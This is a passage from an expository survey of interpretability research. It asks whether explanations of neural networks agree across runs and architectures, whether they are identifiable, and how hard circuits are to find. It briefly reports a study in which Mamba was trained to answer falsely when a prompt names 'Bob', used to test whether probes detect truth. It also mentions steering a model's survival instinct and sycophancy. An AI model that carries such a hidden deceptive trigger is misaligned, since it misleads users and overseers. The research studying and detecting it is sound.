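Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, which claims that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, neurons of one frequency formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variance. The reason lies in the form of these neurons:

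cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The shift φ varies from neuron to neuron, but the factor that depends on a − b is the one from the Pizza.

This undermines the claim that attention has already added the angles in the Clock network. The outputs of the two networks still differ, since Zhong and colleagues found that the right answer's score depended strongly on a − b in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network. Later steps could produce that difference from the same disc. The two papers share their lead authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

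### Choosing the level of an explanation

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two training runs can agree: the network's outputs, its algorithm, the information it represents and its individual parts. For modular addition, two runs agree at some of these levels but not at others.

| What the explanation describes | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes, once training succeeds |
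| The general method of combining several coarse groupings | Yes, in most networks tested |
| The steps, by rotation or midpoint | Disputed |
| The frequencies | Mostly not |
| The numbering of neurons | No, because the order is arbitrary |

Sun and Toneva measure agreement between two networks by making variants of each one, altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its explanation unchanged. They then check whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the explanations are equivalent, each should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

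Sun and Toneva tested the score on 600 transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it partly reflects agreement on the broader strategy. They did not apply it to repeated training runs, and it requires knowing which parts of a network belong to the circuit.

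Any two networks will appear to share an explanation if it is vague enough. An engine could truthfully report that all ten slide networks respond to dark regions, since ink and abnormal nuclei are both dark, but this would hide the difference between them, which matters to the hospital. The engine should give the most detailed statement that passes a causal test in every run, then list what varies. For the adding networks, it could report that all of them combine several frequencies and that this one uses 16, 30 and 56. For the slide networks, it would report that all ten respond to dark regions and that the one the hospital plans to use responds to ink.

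## Do methods that look inside a network carry over to other architectures?

The ten slide networks have the same architecture, so a tool that can read one of them can read them all. If the hospital later buys a network with a completely different design, the tool may not work on it. In 2022 Rumbelow argued for query-only methods because of the same worry about AI in general.

### The argument from future architectures

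Rumbelow argued that some research effort should go into methods that assume less about the model, because the first really dangerous AI system might have a new architecture instead of being a larger version of today's language models. Methods that read the internals of today's networks might not work on it, and adapting them might be difficult. She thought this argument was moderately strong if adaptation was hard and a large enough change of architecture was at least somewhat likely. She was quite uncertain how likely such a change was. She had only an intuition that adaptation would be hard, even for a new kind of feed-forward network trained with gradients, and she planned to investigate.

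One commenter accepted the first premise but argued that researchers should tackle architectures roughly in the order they become dangerous, because making today's systems safe gives researchers time to work on the next kind. Another doubted that general research is the best use of time now, even if current methods won't scale, because work on specific systems gives faster feedback. Both replies depend on forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive.

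The objection that a method can read a model's internals without being tied to one architecture challenges the second premise. If it is right, researchers can avoid methods that will soon be obsolete without limiting themselves to querying the model. The remark about Turing machines counts against the conclusion, because a method that assumes very little about a model may also discover very little.

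Experiments can test the second premise. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) classify mechanistic interpretability as "model-specific", in contrast to methods such as LIME. But this classification is based on how the methods work and doesn't show how hard they are to adapt to other architectures.

### Methods and findings

A method transfers if researchers can use it on a new architecture and get accurate answers, while a finding transfers if something they learned about one network is also true of another. Suppose the hospital trains a sparse autoencoder on its new network. If the features it finds pass causal tests, the method has transferred, even if none of them responds to ink. The finding about ink has transferred only if the new network relies on ink too. Rumbelow's argument is about methods. If findings also transferred, researchers could reuse old explanations,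 but they would still need a working method to check that those explanations fit the new network.

The main methods need different things from a network.

| Method | What the network must provide |
|---|---|
| Probe | A list of numbers for each input, always read at the same place |
| Steering vector | The same, at a place where adding to the numbers changes the output |
| Tuned lens | Layers that all add to one running list of numbers, and a final step that turns this list into output scores |
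| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations from one place, each roughly a sum of a few directions |
| Circuit analysis | Separate parts with known connections, and a way to change one part's signal while the others work as before |
| Attention-based tools | Attention weights |

Transformers meet the first four requirements through the residual stream. This is a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to it. How easy a new architecture is to study may therefore depend on whether it has something similar, even if it looks unfamiliar in other ways.

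### Recurrent networks

Two recurrent architectures from 2023, Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as transformers of equal size. A transformer uses attention to draw information from all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Mamba and RWKV instead compress those tokens into a fixed-size state, which they update at every token.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods developed for transformers on these models. For steering, they used multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a certain behaviour, such as a survival instinct. They averaged a model's activations for the answers that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average for the other answers, and added multiples of the difference to the residual stream. This changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15 in Mamba and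 up to 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering had a very weak effect on sycophancy in both. For some behaviours, steering affected RWKV less than the transformer Llama 2, but more consistently.

The second method, the tuned lens, shows what a network would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and an offset b so that applying the network's own final step to Ah + b, where h is the layer's output, gives predictions close to the network's actual output. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these early predictions improved from layer to layer. In Mamba's first layers, however, the lens returned the input tokens, because these models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out. The method worked, but interpreting the Mamba results required knowing about this shared matrix.

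For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer questions falsely when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and truthfully when it contained "Alice". Probes trained only on "Alice" prompts could still find the correct answer in the activations for "Bob" prompts. Probes trained only on easy questions with "Alice" ranked a true case above a false one more than 70 per cent of the time on hard questions with "Bob", compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two types of probe that learn without labels did worse, as they had in the transformer.

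None of the three methods needed significant changes. Paulo and colleagues also added a method that works only on recurrent models and steers the compressed state instead of the residual stream. Using one pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English", they made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the two added together.

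These results count against the second premise, since the methods did not depend on attention. But Mamba and RWKV are an easy test because, like transformers, they have a residual stream. The methods might still fail on an architecture without one.

There is also evidence that a finding can transfer between architectures. *Towards Universality*, a 2024 comparison of transformers and Mamba, used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features and examined Mamba's induction circuits. An induction circuit continues a pattern that has occurred before. For example, if a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor", the circuit helps to predict "Okafor" the next time "Dr" appears. The paper reports that the circuits in Mamba are highly analogous to those in transformers. Transformers retrieve the earlier name using attention, which Mamba lacks, so the two architectures can use the same method with different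 components.

Attention-based tools need more adaptation. In a simplified recurrent layer whose state is a single number h, the update for token x at position t is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

and the output is cₜhₜ. In Mamba, the values of a, b and c depend on the input. If we substitute the earlier updates into the latest one, we find that the token at an earlier position s contributes to the output at t with weight

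cₜ · aₜ · aₜ₋₁ · … · aₛ₊₁ · bₛ

If every a is 0.5 and every b and c is 1, a token three positions back has a weight of 0.125. These weights can be laid out in a table like attention weights, but they needn't be positive or add up to 1. The table leaves out the rest of the layer, including a convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Barez and colleagues cite work on this "hidden attention" in Mamba and note that researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a transformer, so the same dispute would apply to even a perfect translation.

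### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions, predicts a token for each one, keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. Barez and colleagues note that many interpretability methods measure a model's behaviour by the next token it predicts. Diffusion models fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right, so these methods need a different measure.

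In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. The autoencoders needed no redesign, but the researchers had to make new decisions about which activations to train on and when to steer. Masked and visible positions play different roles, so they trained separate autoencoders for each. To steer, they added a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps, to every position in Dream but only to positions that were still masked in LLaDA.

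They scored steering by how much more of the intended concept appeared in the text, with a bonus or penalty for changes in fluency. Dream scored higher than Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, at five of the six layers they tested. The largest gap was at the deepest layer, where the better of Dream's two autoencoders scored 0.38 and Qwen's scored −0.02. Steering a diffusion model changes the same positions repeatedly, so some of Dream's advantage may come from more frequent intervention rather than better features.

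When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations in Dream's early layers with the autoencoder's reconstructions, using few active features, the model predicted masked tokens better than before. In ordinary language models, this replacement usually makes predictions worse. A faithful copy of the activations should leave the predictions unchanged, so the improvement shows that the autoencoder altered the computation rather than reproducing it, perhaps by removing something that interfered with it.

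Wang and colleagues also used the features to study how the order of filling in tokens affects the computation, a question that doesn't arise for left-to-right models. When Dream filled positions in random order, the strongest features at masked positions changed relatively little between steps. They changed more and then settled when Dream started with the positions it was most confident about.

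### Mixtures of experts and hidden reasoning

A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Probes and autoencoders can still read the residual stream. Circuit analysis is harder because changing one activation may cause routers in later layers to choose different experts. Barez and colleagues explain that this makes it difficult to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the new route.

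The number of possible routes is also very large. A router that picks two of eight experts has 28 possible pairs in each layer, and one that picks eight of 256 has about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations. A circuit found on one set of prompts may cover only a tiny part of what the model can do.

Features would be harder to label in a model that reasons in hidden states, feeding an internal vector back into itself between steps instead of writing a word. A probe could still read the vector, and an autoencoder could still split it into features. But researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the words on which it fires, and these steps have no words. They could instead label features by the questions that activate them, or remove features and test how the final answer changes. Both are less direct than reading the text at each step.

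Methods have been adapted quickly so far, which gives some support to the reply that they can be adapted in time. Mamba appeared in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues published their tests in April 2024. Dream and LLaDA appeared in 2025, and autoencoders for them followed by February 2026. However, these were only the first working versions. After several years of study, researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders give reliable results on transformers. Outsiders would also have less time if a company kept a new architecture secret.

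### One dictionary for several models

If different models represent the same things, researchers could label a single dictionary of features and use it for all of them. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, give every model its own encoder and its own decoder but make them share one list of coefficients. If Z is this list and D⁽ʲ⁾ is the dictionary for model j, the reconstruction of that model's activations is

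Â⁽ʲ⁾ = ZD⁽ʲ⁾

At each training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations and tries to reconstruct every model's activations from that encoding. For example, it might encode a convolutional network's activations for a slide and then try to reconstruct a transformer's activations for the same slide. If feature 12 responds to ink in the convolutional network, it will help with this reconstruction only if the transformer represents ink too.

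A later method called SPARC also forces the same features to be active in every model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that these methods align concepts only by their index. Feature 12, for example, has the same number in each model, but each model keeps its own direction for it. Every additional model also needs another encoder and decoder, which makes the dictionary harder to extend. A shared number may still be enough for someone who only wants to label features once.

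A shared dictionary also tends to hide differences between models. This is a problem for crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of two models from one set of features and were meant partly for finding such differences. A feature's relative norm shows which model it belongs to:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

Here d_A and d_B are the directions the feature adds in models A and B. A relative norm of 1 means that only A uses the feature, 0 that only B does, and 0.5 that both use it equally. Training rewards features that help to reconstruct both models, so few end up near 0 or 1. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B using this measure. The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.17.

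They therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features for Llama, features for Qwen and shared features. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this version found more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. In the real models, it found a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature could turn censorship on and off. The ordinary crosscoder found only a broad version of the Qwen feature that was less exclusive to Qwen, and nothing comparable in Llama.

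Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the shared features correspond by using a steering vector for sycophancy that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. They took the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to this vector and averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighting closer matches more heavily. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector, so the crosscoder hadn't already learned this direction.

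This is good evidence that the two models share more than a numbering of features. However, the user chooses how much of the dictionary to reserve for each model, 5 per cent in this case. Even two identical models would get "exclusive" features, so the number of these features doesn't measure how different the models are. Llama and Qwen are also both transformers. They differ in details such as size and how they split text into tokens, which is a much smaller change than Rumbelow had in mind.

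*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. When crosscoders compare a model with its fine-tuned version, the features' relative norms usually form three groups, one for each model and one for shared features. Here the norms did not divide clearly into three groups, so the number of shared features depends on the chosen cutoffs. With cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, 18,940 features counted as shared.

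### Do large models converge?

If networks became more alike as they improved, findings might transfer more easily to future systems. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but accepts that there is no consensus about what the models converge towards.

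The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) identifies two ways larger models can look more alike than they are. Similarity measures can score wider layers higher even when the layers are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which can favor deeper models because they have more pairs of layers to choose from.

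A simple calculation shows the effect of depth. Suppose that the scores of unrelated layers vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and the best score among 144 independent draws would be about 0.15. Two models with 48 layers each have 2,304 pairs, and the best score would be about 0.17. The larger models would seem more similar even though none of the layers had anything in common. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller.)

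To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that one model's activations no longer corresponded to the other's, then measured how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, the increase with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that compare whole representations. It remained for measures of whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. For example, photographs of wolves and foxes might be closest to a photograph of a dog in both models, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

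Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied by showing that the correction, which is applied to the best score over all pairs of layers, can itself eliminate a real increase in overall similarity. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds that the measures differ in more than scale. Some compare distances and others compare only which items are neighbours, so the contrast between them may not be between global and local structure.

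*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that untrained models were more similar to one another (CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the architecture. More capable trained models could still be more alike than less capable ones. But the agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer, and it was strongest on hard problems where the models reasoned badly. An engine that relied on convergence might therefore describe correctly how a new model represents a question but be wrong about how it reaches the answer.

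*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of this kind can't determine what a representation is about, because they capture only which activations vary together. If every malignant slide in a collection has ink on it, two networks can have identical patterns of similarity across the slides even if one represents ink and the other malignancy. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Testing the networks on slides with ink but no cancer could separate the two, and the paper similarly suggests that future work should study how models use their representations in tasks.

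### Testing for a shared algorithm

Sun and Toneva call their score for comparing two networks Congruity. For networks 1 and 2, the full procedure is:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn network 1's activations into those of its own variant and back, and do the same for networks 1 and 2. Score one point if the variant is at least as close as network 2.
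3. Repeat the comparison from network 2's side, which can add a second point.
4. After n rounds with s points in total, compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

An average of one point per round gives a score of 1, which indicates a shared algorithm, and an average of two points per round gives a score of 0.

Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for the 600 transformers that check lists of numbers. One sorts the list in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks that all the sums are equal. Another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for ties. They translated each program into a transformer, then trained 100 others to follow its steps, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores despite their different sizes, while pairs with different programs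 scored lower.

Sun and Toneva then tested pretrained language models on a task in which two people go to a shop, one hands over a drink, and the model has to name the other person. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. For each model, they made ten variants by replacing the outputs of attention components outside the circuit with their outputs for a sentence with the names swapped, and they compared activations on 200 sentences.

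| Models compared | Average Congruity | Comparisons in which a network's own variant is closer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Pythia | 0.13 | about 94% |
| Within one of the two families | 0.73 | about 64% |
| Within the other family | 0.92 | about 54% |

The last column follows from the formula, assuming that a network's own variant wins at least half the time. The scores agree with what researchers had already found by examining the circuits. If the scores are right, someone who wants to know how Pythia-2.8B does this task could study the far smaller Pythia-160M instead.

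Two pairs were exceptions. Pythia-160M was unusually similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason. The two families also differ in their training data, which might lower the score even if the algorithms were the same. A difference in size didn't have this effect among the 600 small networks, but their training had forced them to follow a given program. A stronger test would include two models from different families that are known to share an algorithm.

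All the networks in these experiments were transformers, but the formula doesn't require that. Researchers could try the test on a transformer and a Mamba model that both continue repeated patterns. They would first have to find which parts of the Mamba model don't matter for the task. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a complete circuit, but it still means changing one part at a time, and in a recurrent model every change also alters the state that later tokens use.

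## Is there one correct explanation, and can it be found?

A high Congruity score suggests that two networks share an algorithm, but it doesn't show which one. An interpretability engine has to specify the algorithm, and a different algorithm might pass all the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria. If explanations of the slide network are not identifiable, two engines could both follow the rules and still give the hospital different explanations.

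### Two ways to test a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping from its steps to parts of the network. For example, the algorithm might check a slide for ink, check it for abnormal nuclei, and answer "malignant" if it finds either. The mapping would link each check to the units that hold its result.

Sun and Toneva distinguish two ways of looking for such an explanation. Researchers can work bottom-up, finding a circuit and then working out what its parts do, or top-down, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for parts of the network that match it.

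To test a circuit C, researchers can run it with the rest of the network switched off and compare its answers with those of the full network M. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which they differ:

error(C) = (1/n) Σ 1[C(x) ≠ M(x)]

To test an algorithm, they use interchange interventions, which move part of a computation from one input to another. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables, such as the result of the ink check. They then run the network on a base input, overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish. The algorithm undergoes the same swap on paper. If the base slide is clean and healthy and the source slide has ink, the algorithm's answer changes to "malignant", so the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)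 is the share of swaps after which they agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap]

### A network small enough to check completely

In 2025 Méloux and colleagues tested whether criteria like these single out one explanation, using networks small enough to examine every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has 18 connections, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of connections might be the circuit. With four possible inputs, a computer can test them all in about a million runs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. According to Sun and Toneva, algorithms and circuits had a many-to-many relationship, so neither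 bottom-up nor top-down methods lead to a unique explanation.

An even smaller network, built by hand, shows how this happens. Its four hidden neurons are

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and it answers 1 if the score p + q + r − 2s is above 0.5.

| x₁, x₂ | p | q | r | s | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
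| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are 15 ways to keep at least one neuron and set the others to zero. Keeping only r gives a circuit error of 25 per cent, because that circuit gets the input (1, 1) wrong. Six of the 15 circuits have no error. The two smallest are {p, q} and {r, s}, which have no neuron in common. {p, q} checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", while {r, s} checks for "at least one, but not both".

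A common way to search for a circuit is to remove neurons one at a time and put a neuron back if its removal changes an answer. Here the search ends with {r, s} if it removes p first, and with {p, q} if it removes r first. Someone who ran the search once would find a small circuit that makes no errors and see no sign that another existed.

Even {r, s} has more than one reading. If we read r as "at least one" and s as "both", the circuit combines two logical statements. If we read r as the number of ones and s as the carry from adding them, r − 2s is the last binary digit of the sum. Both readings correctly predict the circuit's answer on every input and after every swap of r or s.

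Interchange interventions can rule out some explanations that pass the circuit error test. Suppose we claim that the full network computes "the first but not the second" in p. The network agrees with this algorithm on 13 of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs, an IIA of 81 per cent. All three failures have the base (1, 0), where setting p to 0 should change the answer to 0, but r is still active and keeps it at 1. So {p, q} computes XOR perfectly by itself, but it doesn't fully explain how the whole network computes it. If we instead claim that the network computes "both" in s, the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs.

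Other algorithms also get a perfect score. If we swap the entire hidden layer, the network always gives the answer for the source input, so any algorithm whose intermediate result determines the answer will match. One such algorithm counts the ones and checks whether there is exactly one. Another subtracts x₂ from x₁ and checks whether the result differs from zero. Even a list of the inputs and their answers qualifies. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a network's input-output pairs form a two-node causal model that is an abstraction of the network. If we add a second hidden layer that copies the four numbers, each of these algorithms fits either layer equally well.

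| What we fix | What can still vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | The circuit | {p, q} or {r, s} |
| The circuit | Its interpretation | Logical statements or binary addition |
| The network, with perfect IIA | The algorithm | Counting or subtracting |
| The algorithm | Its location | The original layer or its copy |

Enumerating every circuit soon becomes impossible as networks grow. An XOR network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each would have 130 connections and about 10³⁹ possible circuits.

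Researchers can still look for alternatives to a circuit they have found. Earlier work had identified small sets of neurons that hold the intermediate steps when a language model names the capital of the state containing a given city. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines how much of such a set is necessary and whether separate parts of it are each sufficient. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If the slide network behaves the same way, explanations will be least certain for borderline slides, which are the ones a pathologist is most likely to ask about.

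### When the mapping can be any function

A variable in an algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers therefore often use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and convert the list back into activations. A linear map changes only the directions we measure along, for example from east and north to north-east and north-west. A non-linear map can rearrange the activations in much more complicated ways.

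Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. The theorem has four further assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts and for digital images.
- Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer.
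- At every layer, there must be activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The XOR network shows why these assumptions make alignment easy. Consider an algorithm that copies x₁ into a variable and then compares it with x₂. Each of the four inputs produces a different list of activations, so a map can relabel the list for (1, 0) as "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0". If we replace the value of x₁ in that label with 0 from another input, the map converts the result into the activations for (0, 0), and the network outputs 0, as the algorithm requires. This works for all 16 pairs of inputs. But the match is mostly due to the map, which identifies the input and selects activations that produce the right output.

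The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on two tasks. In one, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With linear maps, algorithms that computed one or both of these comparisons as intermediate steps matched the network much less well in its third layer than in earlier layers. With non-linear maps the drop disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop alone does not show where the network does the comparison. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent IIA even for networks with random weights.

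The theorem's prediction did not hold in practice for every algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tried. One algorithm, which copied the first list before computing the answer, scored about 50 per cent with every type of map. They suspect that their map was too small to learn this alignment, since the information seemed to be present in the activations.

The other task, naming the person who receives something, was the one on which Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless gave perfect alignment for randomly initialised models of every size, which couldn't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because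 it assumes that the network solves the task. For the small models, alignment was lower after training than before, possibly because training had made the relevant information harder to access.

These results weaken the case for causal tests as a remedy for misleading explanations. If a flexible map sits between the algorithm and the network, swapping activations may produce the predicted change only because the map learned to produce it, so the change is not necessarily direct evidence of how the network works.

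### Limiting the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a complex non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA from random initialization to the end of training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only when training was complete. A test with linear maps can therefore distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

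Using only linear maps relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that networks encode information in linear parts of their activation space. Sutter and colleagues say their results intuitively favour the hypothesis but that they can't justify this formally, and they cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear test could miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. Using a method that assumes linear encoding to find out how a network encodes information also risks circular reasoning.

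Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, IIA was low, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names instead of how the model handles names in general. For the slide network, an engine could fit the map on slides from some laboratories and test it on slides from the rest. It should also fit a map of the same type to a re-randomised copy of the network, and discount any alignment that the copy also achieves.

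Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which can also succeed by learning the task themselves. Some measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, while others weighed its accuracy against its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate never reached a conclusion, so it offers no agreed limit for alignment maps.

Even a strict limit on the map does not guarantee a unique explanation. The counting and subtracting algorithms both fit the XOR network without any map. Song and colleagues' theorem on sparse autoencoders guarantees a unique dictionary of features, but only under strong assumptions. People could agree on all the features and still disagree about the algorithm that uses them.

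### What no program can decide

Even if we settle on criteria that only one explanation can meet, an engine still has to find that explanation. Rice's theorem (1953) seems to rule this out. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints "malignant". Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no checking program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

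The proof uses the halting problem. If a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "malignant", we could use it to determine whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "malignant", and check whether it ever prints the word, which it does only if P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

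Rice's theorem does not directly apply to the slide network, which performs a fixed number of steps and so always finishes. There are also finitely many digital slides of a given size, so in principle we could run the network on every one and determine any property of its behaviour. In practice there are far too many. Even black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A language model that could write and reread notes of unlimited length might be able to run any program, and the theorem would then be relevant to the whole system.

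Rice's theorem also concerns what a program does rather than how it does it. The circuits {p, q} and {r, s} compute the same function, so a property of that function can't distinguish them. The theorem rules out only a checker that succeeds on every program. An engine could still be useful if it succeeded on most of the networks that people train. For finite networks, the more relevant limit is the amount of computation needed.

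### The cost of finding a small circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how much computation it takes to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. Transformers also contain such layers. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the network's answer when the others are switched off. The main problem is to find one with at most u neurons, or to establish that none exists.

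For a known input, this problem is NP-complete. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast for all large networks, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical, since a network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons.

If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, even checking a proposal is hard, because one unusual input could prove it wrong. Adolfi and colleagues showed that this version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class of problems most researchers believe to be harder still. They suggest the difference partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test dataset and fail elsewhere.

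The general problem remains intractable even when the network is shallow or the circuit sought is very small. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or as close to it in percentage terms as the user wants. Counting the circuits that reproduce a behaviour is also hard, so it is hard to determine how many alternatives there are to an engine's explanation.

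Removing neurons one at a time is fast, but it solves an easier problem. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it gives the right answer and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes that answer. Suppose we remove p, then q, then r from the XOR network with the input (1, 0). The answer changes only when we remove r, so {r, s} is a quasi-minimal circuit with r as its breaking point, even though s is unnecessary for this input. The circuits that popular search programs return may similarly contain many neurons that don't contribute to the behaviour being explained.

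An engine can answer some narrower questions quickly. It can efficiently search for neurons that are active on every slide in one set and inactive on every slide in another, such as slides with and without ink. If someone already suspects 20 neurons, the engine can check whether any combination of them is essential by trying about a million combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

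All these hardness results describe the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests they don't. For known inputs, researchers can also translate the search into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good software exists. This might work well on many networks, though it can't be fast on all of them.

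### Networks with a known algorithm

One way to evaluate an engine is to test it on a network built to run a known algorithm. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, translates short programs directly into a transformer's weights. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits, and their weights resemble those of ordinary models more than Tracr's do. Sun and Toneva combined both approaches for their 600 transformers, using a training technique from the InterpBench team to make variants of the hard-coded ones.

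These networks can reveal an engine's mistakes. Suppose a network sorts its input, but the engine reports that it counts duplicates, and the report's causal predictions turn out to be false. We can then tell that the engine has failed without relying on anyone's impression of whether its report sounded plausible. Researchers can also use such networks to compare engines, or to measure how often a search method leaves out a necessary part.

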